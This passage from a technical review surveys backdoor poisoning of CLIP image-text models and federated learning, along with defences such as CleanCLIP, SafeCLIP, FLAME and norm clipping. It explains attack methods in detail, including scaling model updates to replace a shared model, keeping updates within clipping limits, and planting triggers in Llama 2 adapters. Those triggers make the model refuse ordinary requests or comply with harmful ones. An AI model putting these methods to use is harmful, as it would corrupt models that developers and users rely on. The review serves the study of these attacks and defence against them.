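Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. The trigger patch covered about 0.5% of each picture it was added to. Each model could hold only one backdoor, so they trained 32 models for each setting. With 300 poisoned picture-caption pairs, the attack succeeded about half the time in zero-shot classification, and accuracy on clean pictures did not fall measurably.

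Targeted poisoning, which makes the model misclassify one chosen picture without a backdoor, took far fewer poisoned captions. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three falsely captioned copies of the picture, and 20% of the time with 15 copies in a set of 15 million image-caption pairs.

The backdoor experiments took about 10,000 hours of GPU time, so Carlini and Terzis devised a cheaper measure for further questions. They put the patch on many unrelated pictures and compared the embeddings. Two pictures with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, while two without it had about 0.1. Their "backdoor z-score" divides this difference by the normal spread of similarities between clean pictures:

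$$z=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{triggered}}-\bar{s}_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}$$

(The published formula has the variance in the denominator, but the reported values fit division by the standard deviation $\sigma$.) A backdoored model typically scored about 5. The measure shows whether triggered pictures cluster together, but not whether the cluster lies near the target's captions, so a high score is only indirect evidence of a working backdoor.

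By this measure, larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. With 300 poisoned pairs, the result stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, which suggests that the attack depends on the number of poisoned pairs rather than their share of the dataset.

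The results of these backdoor tests are consistent with either a minimum number of poisoned pairs or a minimum poison rate. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the attack worked in a set of 1 million but weakened at 2 million, where the poison rate was 0.00375%. Three hundred pairs would fall to that rate only in a set of 8 million, which is larger than any set tested.

The minimum also depends on the details of the attack. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) got a success rate of 95% with 75 poisoned pairs among the same 3 million. They trained for about twice as many passes through the data as Carlini and Terzis, and their false captions resembled the ones used for zero-shot classification. Carlini and Terzis had deliberately assumed that the attacker didn't know those captions.

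Carlini and Terzis found that a model could be backdoored for zero-shot classification while a linear classifier on the same encoder was not, which remains unexplained. A possible reason is that the poisoned pairs pull triggered pictures towards captions about, say, bananas, but not towards pictures of bananas. This would affect zero-shot classification, which compares pictures with captions, more than a linear classifier, which learns only from pictures.

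### Retraining on clean pairs

CleanCLIP is a defence that fine-tunes a backdoored model on captioned pictures known to be clean. It keeps the usual CLIP loss and adds a second loss that treats pictures and text separately. The second loss pulls each picture's embedding towards that of an altered copy, and each caption's embedding towards that of a reworded copy. A picture's embedding then depends more on the picture's content and less on associations the encoder learned from captions.

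Bansal and colleagues backdoored a model with 1,500 poisoned pairs, using a patch, and retrained it on 100,000 clean pairs. Neither loss was enough by itself:

| Retraining | Attack success rate | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Separate losses only | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked half the time. Triggers that cover the whole picture were easier to remove. Bansal and colleagues also reduced the success rate to zero by retraining the image encoder on 50,000 clean pictures with correct labels, but this method requires labels and produces a classifier for only one task.

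CleanCLIP does not make training on poisoned data safe. When Bansal and colleagues trained on the poisoned set with both losses from the start, three of four attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

BadCLIP (2023), an attack by Siyuan Liang and others, can survive retraining. With an ordinary trigger, the model groups the marked pictures in a separate cluster, which the CleanCLIP defence breaks up by retraining on clean pairs. BadCLIP instead optimises the trigger so that marked pictures land where the model already places the target class. Retraining on clean pairs preserves that region, and so preserves much of the backdoor.

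Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, compared the two kinds of attack on OpenAI's own CLIP model, which they backdoored by retraining it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. They also tested a new defence. For a small sample of captions, CleanerCLIP writes one short version that keeps the meaning and one that changes a noun, verb or adjective, and then trains the model to prefer the first. The attack success rates were:

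| Attack | No defence | CLIP loss only | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 62.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| BadCLIP | 99.3% | 96.2% | 69.9% | 17.9% |

Both defences lowered zero-shot accuracy from about 59% to between 51% and 53%. Xun and colleagues also rewrote three times as many captions per round against BadCLIP as against the other attacks. A defender would know to do this only if they knew which attack to expect.

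### Keeping poisoned pairs apart during training

A developer who trains a model on web data needs a defence that works before the backdoor forms. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) presents one called RoCLIP. On every third pass through the data, RoCLIP ignores the original captions and matches each picture with the most similar caption in a large random pool. A picture of a dog with a false caption about trucks will usually get a caption about dogs, or at least not one about trucks, which weakens the false association. RoCLIP also randomly crops and recolours the pictures and changes words in the captions.

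On 1 million image-caption pairs, 150 of which carried a patch, RoCLIP cut the backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. A separate attack on 16 chosen pictures succeeded on 15 without the defence and on two with it. The random changes may provide most of the protection against backdoors. In a smaller test, they lowered the success rate from 42.3% to 0.33% without the caption pool, while the pool alone lowered it to 0.67%. The pool mattered more against attacks on single pictures.

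RoCLIP lowers accuracy because many clean pictures also lose their correct captions. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) found that zero-shot accuracy fell by nearly 10 points on average over ten datasets when they swapped captions every second pass to resist stronger attacks.

Their replacement, SafeCLIP, first tries to identify trustworthy pairs. It trains the two encoders separately for five passes, so that pictures of dogs group together, as do captions about trucks. One pass with the CLIP loss at a very low learning rate then loosely links the picture groups to the caption groups. A poisoned picture should still be far from its false caption at this point, so SafeCLIP puts the pairs with the highest similarity in a "safe" set and the rest in a "risky" set. It uses only the safe pairs to train the link between pictures and captions, and uses the risky pairs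 to train each encoder separately. The safe set grows by 1% of the data after every pass.

On 1 million pairs, SafeCLIP's first safe set contained 11% of the data and had a poison rate of about 0.0004%, down from 0.05%. In tests by Yang and colleagues on 3 million pairs, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of every attack to 0.3% or less without reducing average accuracy. They acknowledge that when poisoned pairs made up 0.5% of the data, it could not separate most of them from the clean ones.

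### Finding poisoned pairs by their neighbours

The clustering that makes a backdoor effective can also make it detectable. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, train a model on the suspect data and examine the embeddings in random batches of 2,048 pairs. Training moves all the poisoned pictures to one region, away from the clean ones. But at a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch contains only 0.2 poisoned pictures on average, so a poisoned picture is usually the only one in its batch and its nearest neighbours are far away.

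One of their scores compares the space around a picture $q$ with the space around its neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from a point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The score is high when $q$ is isolated but its neighbours are not. Huang and colleagues set $k$ to 16. When they raised the poison rate to 10%, the method nearly failed because the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned picture were often poisoned too. It worked again when they set $k$ to 256.

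With ResNet-50, a common image encoder, a poisoned picture scored higher than a clean one at least 97% of the time for every trigger. The method was less reliable with ViT-B/16, a newer type of encoder, where this figure fell to 71% for a patch on correctly captioned pictures. Huang and colleagues suggest searching with ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on the cleaned data. The search takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, but the defender has to train one model before it and another after it, and each takes about 100 GPU hours.

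They then deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores under a related measure, trained a new model on the rest and compared it with RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. The attack success rates were:

| Trigger | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Deleting outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, correct captions | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
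| Slight warping | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, different targets | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP did much worse here than in their developers' tests, where a faint overlay succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on the same dataset. Huang and colleagues used a lower poison rate, which should have made the attack easier for SafeCLIP to block. Deleting outliers did best overall but left some backdoors partly intact. Adding a loss that trains each encoder separately, as SafeCLIP does, cut all the remaining success rates to 0.3% or less.

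Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the model to make poisoned pictures look less isolated. This did not help the attacker, but attackers could adapt in many other ways.

### A trigger that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues applied their method to the original Conceptual Captions data and found that many of the most isolated pictures were placeholders for photographs that were no longer online. They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These made up about 0.03% of the data, a larger share than many deliberate attacks use.

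Huang and colleagues suspected that the cake had become an accidental trigger. Starting from one of the cake pictures, they searched for a pattern that would move any picture's embedding towards the cake caption. When they added the pattern to ordinary photographs, their own model chose that caption 92.4% of the time. A similar search on a publicly released model gave a rate of 98.9%. That model was built with OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and was trained on a different, larger dataset of about 12 million pairs.

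They conclude that unintentional backdoors exist in web data and possibly in popular released models. If so, a model can acquire a backdoor without an attacker, and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it. Finding a backdoor would then not prove that someone planted it, and developers would have reason to remove repeated pairs even from data they trust.

The evidence does not show this. As a control, Huang and colleagues searched for patterns that would make the model choose "great white shark", and these succeeded only 45% and 13% of the time. But the control searches began with random values, while the cake search began with a picture of a cake. A model without a backdoor might also choose a cake caption for a photograph with a cake pasted on it. A fairer control would begin with a picture of a shark, or use a kind of cake that appears only a few times in the data.

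### Larger and newer models

Bansal and colleagues backdoored OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, by retraining the finished model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack succeeded 94.6% of the time, and zero-shot accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. The CleanCLIP defense then lowered the success rate to 17%. The experiment tests tampering with a trained model and doesn't show what the same 1,500 pairs would do among the original 400 million.

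The newest version of BadCLIP, *BadCLIP++*, is much stronger. Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested it on five families of image-text models and report a 99.99% success rate with 0.3% of the data poisoned. The rate stayed above 99.9% under nineteen defences but fell to 65% in physical-world tests of the trigger. The full method also changes how the model trains, so these results are better evidence of the danger of downloading a model than of the danger of false captions on the web.

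Huang and colleagues extended their tests of training from scratch to the larger dataset of about 12 million pairs. A patch on 0.01% of the pictures again succeeded every time, and their detection scores for it stayed above 99%. However, they kept the poison rate the same, so the number of poisoned pairs grew with the dataset. Neither their experiments nor those of Carlini and Terzis show how many pairs an attacker would need among 400 million. A few hundred might be enough if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, but a rate of 0.01% would require 40,000.

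Recent work on defences also covers models that their users cannot retrain. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) still relies on retraining, which it tests against patches and invisible warping. But *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) points out that developers often build CLIP's encoder into a larger system without changing it. A defender may then have neither the parameters nor any clean pictures for testing. Such a defender cannot use CleanCLIP, RoCLIP, SafeCLIP or the deletion of outliers, and can only check the pictures that go in or the embeddings that come out.

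## How can one participant put a backdoor into a model trained by many?

A malicious participant can train a backdoored copy of the shared model and scale up its changes so that they survive being averaged with everyone else's. In experiments published in 2018, a single participant could do this in one round of training. Later attacks aim to make the backdoor last longer or make it harder to notice, and some target image encoders or large language models. Most of the newer tests had between 5 and 25 participants, of whom a fifth or more were malicious.

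### Federated averaging

In each round of federated learning, the server combines the participants' changes to the shared model as follows:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\big)$$

Here $G^t$ is the shared model at round $t$, and $L_i^{t+1}$ is participant $i$'s copy after local training. Of the $n$ participants, $m$ take part in the round. The server's learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the shared model moves. If $\eta = n/m$, the new model is the average of the $m$ copies, and with a smaller $\eta$ it moves only part of the way to that average. The server multiplies each participant's change by $\eta/n$ before adding it to the shared model. Some systems give more weight to participants with more data.

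The usual reason for training this way is privacy. A phone maker can improve its keyboard's word suggestions without collecting what people type. But the changes participants send can still reveal a lot about their data, so some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined change. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the server then can't tell whether a participant sent something malicious, or which one did. The systems they examined also didn't check that participants had trained the model correctly.

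In some systems, the server can see every participant's changes to the model. *FedGraph*, for example, proposes a defence for this case. Even then, an unusual change doesn't prove an attack, because honest participants have different data and so send different changes.

### Replacing the shared model

To keep averaging from diluting the backdoor, an attacker who uses model replacement chooses the model $X$ that the server should end up with and works backwards. Setting $G^{t+1}=X$ in the formula and solving for the attacker's own submission $\tilde{L}$ gives:

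$$\tilde{L} = G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^t) - \sum_{\text{others}}\big(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\big)$$

The attacker doesn't know the last term, which is the sum of the honest changes. But the attack assumes that these changes nearly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore them:

$$\tilde{L} \approx G^t + \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G^t)$$

An attacker might want to move one weight in the shared model from 2.0 to 2.5. In this example, each participant's change counts for one tenth, and the honest participants' changes to the weight add up to zero. If the attacker submitted 2.5, the shared weight would move only to 2.05. The attacker therefore multiplies the desired change of 0.5 by ten and submits 7.0. The server divides the change of 5.0 by ten, adds it to 2.0 and gets 2.5. If the honest participants' changes added up to −1.0 instead, the result would be 2.4.

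Early in training, honest participants all push the model in similar directions. Their changes come closest to cancelling out late in training, when the shared model has learned what everyone's data have in common and the remaining changes mostly reflect how each participant's data differ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the first rounds faded quickly, while those planted as the model converged tended to last. The multiplier doesn't have to be exact, since the backdoor also worked well with smaller values.

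### Tests on pictures and next words

In the first set of experiments, 100 simulated participants trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures in ten categories. In each round, the server chose ten participants at random and added one hundredth of each one's change to the shared model. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. The trigger was one of three features already present in some of the pictures: green paint, a racing stripe or a striped wall behind the car. Only the attacker had pictures with the chosen feature, between 12 and 30 of them.

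When the server chose the attacker for one round, the backdoor's success rate rose immediately to almost 100% and then gradually declined. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not change. An attacker who poisoned the training data without scaling up the resulting model update could not plant the backdoor in one round. Over 100 rounds, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned data.

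Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three pictures that they had kept out of the attacker's training. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat green cars in general. The researchers also ran a broader test, using a small pixel pattern that the attacker could add to any picture. Model replacement again planted the backdoor, while data poisoning alone succeeded only 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance. But the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary pictures for model replacement to work. With fewer, the backdoored model classified most pictures as birds.

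The second set of experiments used posts by 83,293 Reddit users to train a model that predicts the next word. Each user was one participant, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to suggest a particular last word, such as a brand name, whenever anyone typed the beginning of a chosen sentence, which served as the trigger. As before, when a single attacker was chosen for just one round, the backdoor worked almost every time at first. Even a backdoor that faded quickly lasted for more than 20 rounds. One attacker could also plant ten such backdoors at once, each at least 90% successful, while overall accuracy fell by less than 1%.

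Controlling 0.01% of the users, or about eight people, was enough for an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. At that share, random selection would pick a malicious user only about once in 100 rounds, so the average probably depends heavily on how early that happens. To do as well with poisoned data alone, an attacker would need 400 malicious users (about 0.5%) according to the paper's introduction, but about 2,000 (2.5%) according to its results section. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer malicious users.

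### Splitting the trigger

If several malicious participants all use the same trigger, their changes may look suspiciously alike. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2019) introduced the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which avoids this by dividing the trigger among the malicious participants. They split a pattern into four small pieces. Each malicious participant trains only on pictures with one piece, so nobody's training data contain the complete trigger. After training, the attacker adds the complete trigger to a picture.

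*ADCA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested DBA on image encoders that participants trained together without labels. DBA succeeded 56% to 65% of the time, while two attacks with an undivided trigger succeeded 60% to 72% of the time. Only the results for the paper's own attack, which adds another method of coordinating the attackers, support its conclusion that divided triggers outperform undivided ones. Success rates also fell sharply when the four pieces of the trigger were in different corners of the picture. The paper attributes this to the network processing small areas of the picture at a time, which makes it hard to combine pieces that are far apart.

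### Choosing rare inputs

Honest participants can unknowingly undo a backdoor. If some of them have correctly labelled pictures of green cars, their training teaches the model that green cars are cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest this is why the striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car one. They also measured how much an attacker had to change the word-prediction model to plant different backdoors. Replacing a very common word in the trigger sentence with one about 800 times rarer halved the required change, while choosing a rarer target word increased it.

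*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) turned this observation into a general method. Its "edge-case" backdoors use inputs that a model should handle easily but that rarely occur in honest participants' data. In one test, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The honest participants had photographs of other planes but almost none in that airline's colours, so little in their data contradicted the false label. The method also worked on recognising handwritten digits, predicting the next word and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

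Because the inputs are rare, the backdoor affects few users, which limits the damage, but it is also hard to find by testing. The harm can still fall mostly on one group, for instance if the rare inputs are photographs of people in a particular traditional costume. The paper also proves that a model fully robust to backdoors must also be robust to adversarial examples, which was an unsolved problem.

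A trigger need not be rare if a large enough share of the participants is malicious. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Beyond Corner Patches*, used sunglasses as the trigger in photographs of people. An image-editing model added the sunglasses, and the attackers labelled everyone wearing them as black-haired. Two of the eight participants were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. With plain averaging, a simple attack that did not scale up its changes to the model succeeded 77% of the time on one network and 92% on another. The paper's more elaborate attack reached 81% and 92%, so it did little better than the simple one when the server had no defence.

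### Using weights that others leave alone

Honest training can gradually overwrite a backdoor as it changes the model's weights, even when no training data contradicts the backdoor. Neurotoxin, a method by Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), is meant to prevent this. The attacker uses the latest change to the shared model to estimate which weights honest participants change most, then stores the backdoor in the others. In tests on ten language and image tasks, the method could double how long a backdoor lasted.

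The Reddit experiments help explain why this works. Word embeddings made up 94% of the weights in that model, and a participant changed a word's embedding only if the word appeared in their posts. A backdoor tied to a rare sentence was therefore stored partly in weights that few other participants changed.

*HPE* applies the same idea to image encoders. The attacker keeps a running record of which weights change least from round to round and confines the backdoor to them. The attacker also keeps the submitted model close to the shared one. The backdoor's success rate was 99.4% when the attacker stopped taking part and 96.1% after another 100 rounds of honest training. A rival attack's success rate fell from 95.8% to 58.7% over the same period. The two attacks differ in several other ways, so the choice of weights may explain only part of the gap.

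### Encoders trained without labels

Participants can also train an image encoder together by contrastive learning. As with other encoders trained without labels, the attacker has to move the embeddings of triggered pictures towards those of the target class, but averaging across participants weakens the association between the trigger and that class.

BADFSS, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), was an early attack of this kind. The attacker uses contrastive learning with class labels to make the encoder represent triggered pictures and target pictures similarly. A second step, attention alignment, is meant to keep the attacker's encoder consistent with the shared one. According to *HPE*, BADFSS needs a high poison rate and assumes that the later classifier will use the same dataset as the encoder.

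In *IPBA*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for a trigger that people can't see. Existing invisible triggers worked poorly in this setting, and one that slightly warps the picture succeeded at most 15% of the time. They attribute this to such triggers resembling the random recolouring and other changes that contrastive learning teaches an encoder to ignore. In IPBA, a small network learns to alter each picture faintly but differently from those random changes. Without the requirement to differ, success in one test fell from 99.9% to 42.3%. The malicious participant then trains the encoder much as in BadEncoder.

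HPE makes better use of a small number of poisoned pictures. The malicious participant generates extra embeddings near those of the triggered pictures and trains the encoder to treat them as more views of the same picture. A second loss pulls the embeddings of different triggered pictures together. The attack remained strong when only 0.2% of the data was poisoned.

ADCA combines a divided trigger with cooperation between rounds. An honest participant starts each round from the shared model, in which averaging has already weakened the backdoor. The malicious participants instead combine their own models, giving more weight to those that resemble the others, and start from the result. Both parts helped, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which helped more.

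| Attack | Malicious participants | Rounds | Success rate across datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPBA | 1 of 5 | 200 | 93% to 99.9% |
| HPE | 1 of 5 | 100 | 92% to 99.4% |
| ADCA | 5 of 25 | 25 | 86% to 97% |

In all three set-ups a fifth of the participants were malicious, so averaging diluted the backdoor far less than in the experiments with 100 or 83,293 participants. The three papers also share a lead author, and their comparisons with earlier attacks need an independent check. HPE and ADCA both report success rates of 65.94% for BadEncoder and 60.28% for BADFSS on a traffic-sign classifier built on an encoder trained on the STL-10 dataset. Their experiments used different training methods and different numbers of participants and rounds, so identical results would be surprising if the attacks had been run separately for each paper.

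### Prompts and adapters for large models

Large models take a lot of computation to retrain and a lot of bandwidth to send back and forth, so participants often freeze the model and train only a small addition to it. With CLIP, the addition can be a learned prompt, a short series of vectors that goes into the text encoder along with the name of each class. In *SABRE-FL* (2025), each participant trains the prompt on its own data and sends only the prompt to the server.

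Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BadPromptFL*, showed that malicious participants can exploit this even though they cannot change CLIP itself. The attackers alternately adjust the prompt and the trigger, a faint noise pattern over the whole picture, so that pictures with the trigger match the text for the target class. They share the trigger only with each other and send just their prompts to the server, which averages them with the honest participants' prompts. The paper calls this the first such attack, though SABRE-FL, a defence against backdoors in the same setting, had appeared two months earlier.

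When all participants had similar data, the attack succeeded 63% to 97% of the time across eight datasets with CLIP's newer type of image encoder. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about one percentage point. When each participant had only some of the classes, the success rate ranged from 68% to 99.5%, but with an older image encoder it was as low as 32% on one dataset. In most tests, the success rate approached 100% once more than a fifth of the participants were malicious.

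It is unclear how much of this is due to a backdoor. The image encoder is frozen, so a triggered picture has the same embedding whichever prompt the participants train. The attackers adjust the noise until that embedding matches the target text, which is close to how one makes an adversarial example. A fair control would test the same noise with a prompt trained only by honest participants, but those entries are blank in the paper's tables. In one test, a defence that gives less weight to suspicious prompts reduced the attack's success rate to 1.7%, which suggests the malicious prompts mattered there.

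For language models, the small addition is often an adapter. The usual method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices alongside them. In the *FedGraph* experiments, the adapter for a Llama 2 model with 6.7 billion weights had about 17 million. Ten participants trained it for 20 rounds, and up to four of them were malicious. They used five known ways of poisoning language models, with these results under plain averaging:

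| What the attacker wants from Llama 2 | Success with trigger | Same behaviour without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Negative answers | 44% to 92% | 0% to 3% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 40% to 91% | 0% to 1% |
| Misjudging the sentiment of a text | 67% to 74% | 37% to 51% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 43% to 57% | 40% to 47% |

The first two attacks planted clear backdoors, but the last mostly did not, because the model complied with harmful requests almost as often without the trigger. The poisoned training seems to have weakened its refusals in general. Results also varied between models. Mistral, another model of similar size, gave negative answers in only 7% to 38% of triggered cases.

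A shared language model can also acquire a backdoor when every participant is honest. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) considered an attacker who publishes poisoned examples that participants include in their own data. Ten participants trained adapters for two language models to answer questions. The backdoor succeeded between 93% and 99.5% of the time when 10% of everyone's data was poisoned, and more than 70% of the time when 2% was poisoned.

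The backdoor's success depended on how many participants had poisoned data. At a poison rate of 10%, it worked less than 1% of the time if one participant in ten had poisoned examples, and more than 60% of the time if four in ten did. Honest participants do not scale up their changes, so averaging protects the shared model when only a few of them have poisoned data.

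## Do federated backdoors survive defences and realistic numbers of participants?

A server that limits the size of each participant's change can usually stop an attacker from replacing the shared model in a single round. Slower attacks have got past this limit and most other defences, but typically when the attacker controlled between 0.5% and 25% of participants. In a service that runs on millions of phones, a realistic share is probably 0.1% or less, and few backdoor tests have used a share that low.

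### Limiting each change and adding noise

The simplest defence is norm clipping. The server measures the length of each participant's change $\Delta_i$ across all the weights and shrinks any change longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_i}{\max\big(1,\ \|\Delta_i\|/M\big)}$$

The attacker in the earlier example wants to move one shared weight from 2.0 to 2.5, and their change counts for one tenth. Without a limit, a change of 5.0 does this in one round. If the server caps changes at 1.0, it shrinks the 5.0 to 1.0, and the shared weight moves by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The attacker can still reach 2.5, but has to take part in five rounds, and honest participants may push the weight back in the meantime.

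Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested this defence on EMNIST, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 digits each. Each person was one participant, and 30 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones, so the trigger was a style of handwriting. Unlike in earlier tests, honest participants could hold correctly labelled sevens in the same handwriting.

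Without a defence, success depended mainly on how many participants were malicious. The attack worked well when 3.3% of participants were malicious, enough for one in every round, and got weaker below 1%. At 0.33%, a malicious participant took part only once every ten rounds. Sun and colleagues then tested clipping against an attacker who took part in every round and knew the limit. In most rounds, 90% of honest changes were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. The backdoor survived a limit of 5, but adding a little random noise to the model as well made the attack much less successful.

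Clipping worked less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the digit experiment, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time without a defence and 16% with a clipping limit of 5 plus noise. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time with a limit of 10. On a set of tweets, the attack succeeded 35% of the time despite both clipping and noise.

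A server can clip updates more tightly or add more noise, but both interfere with honest training. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attack still worked against clipping and noise when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop it greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Discarding outliers

Other defences try to leave malicious changes out of the average. With a trimmed mean, the server drops the highest and lowest few values for each weight and averages the rest. If nine honest participants propose changes between −0.3 and 0.3 and the attacker proposes 5.0, the server drops the 5.0. A change of 0.25 would stay in the average, but would add only about 0.03 to the shared weight.

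Krum compares participants' whole changes and keeps only the one closest to the others, which discards most of the honest training. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues reported 46.9% accuracy with Krum and 86.6% with plain averaging on CIFAR-10 pictures spread unevenly over 1,000 participants. Multi-Krum, which repeats the selection and averages the changes it picks, reached 86.2%.

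Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined several of these ideas. In each round, the server:

1. measures the angle between every pair of submitted models, which an attacker cannot alter just by scaling up a change;
2. looks for one cluster that contains more than half of the participants, and discards everyone outside it;
3. measures how far each submitted model, including the discarded ones, is from the previous shared model, and clips the remaining changes to the median distance $S_t$;
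4. averages the clipped models and adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed factor.

Honest participants' changes get smaller as training goes on, so the limit and the noise shrink with them. In its developers' tests on three datasets, FLAME reduced the success rate of a form of model replacement from 82–100% to zero and hardly changed ordinary accuracy. Against an edge-case backdoor, which uses rare inputs as its trigger, FLAME reduced the success rate from 43% to 4%, but accuracy also fell from 84% to 79%.

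When 80 of 200 participants were malicious and each poisoned a different share of its data, FLAME's clustering alone caught none of them, but clipping and noise still reduced the backdoor's success to zero. FLAME fails once malicious participants are in the majority. Nguyen and colleagues prove that enough noise removes any backdoor from a linear model, but they rely on experiments for neural networks.

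### Attacks that stay within the limits

An attacker who knows how far the server allows an update to move from the shared model can train a backdoored model that stays within that limit. Wang and colleagues did this in *Attack of the Tails* with their edge-case backdoor for Southwest Airlines planes. Their test had 200 participants, and the attacker took part in one round out of ten. With a carefully chosen distance, the backdoor got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, weak noise and a defence based on a type of median.

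Krum even strengthened the attack. When it selected the poisoned update, it discarded all the honest ones, so the attacker replaced the whole model without scaling up the update. An attacker who could only poison data failed against Krum and Multi-Krum on this task but got past clipping.

Filtering can also exclude honest participants with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected their updates. Multi-Krum selected them only when several of these participants took part in the same round. Adding stronger noise could block the backdoor, but it reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other pictures.

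They also argue that no defence can be complete. Suppose an attacker changes the weights $W$ of one layer by $\Delta$. For every clean example, the layer's output should stay the same, so $\Delta x = 0$, where $x$ is the input to that layer. For every example with the trigger, the output should change as it would if someone had turned the picture into an adversarial example, so $\Delta x = W\varepsilon_x$, where $\varepsilon_x$ is the resulting shift in $x$. If the vectors $x$ are linearly independent, these equations always have a solution, and its size is at most

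$$\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the adversarial alteration, $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of triggered examples and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of all the vectors $x$. So if small alterations can fool a network, it has a backdoored version nearby. However, the vectors can only be independent if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. The proof shows that the backdoored weights exist, but not that one participant could move a server's average to them.

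A second result is that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. The proof treats any disagreement with the correct answers, on any possible input, as a backdoor. A detector that catches most backdoors in practice could still exist. A third result says that searches based on gradients will probably miss a backdoor confined to a tiny region of possible inputs. (The region in the printed proof sketch actually contains about half of all inputs, but a higher threshold would fix this.)

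### Independent tests

Developers usually test a new attack or defence under conditions they choose themselves. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, ran many of them under the same conditions. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 participants with uneven data. Ten were malicious, and the server chose ten participants at random in each round. The attack lasted 300 rounds. The average success rates over the last 30 were:

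| Server's method | Fixed patch | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| Clipping | 49% | 47% | 90% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 83% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 5% | 33% | 32% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 12% | 35% | 61% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84% | 58% | 100% | 100% |

A3FL and IBA adjust the trigger to suit the shared model. Such triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had poisoned anything, so these attacks are partly adversarial examples. The Multi-Krum defence had an unrealistic advantage because Dao and colleagues told the server how many malicious participants were in each round.

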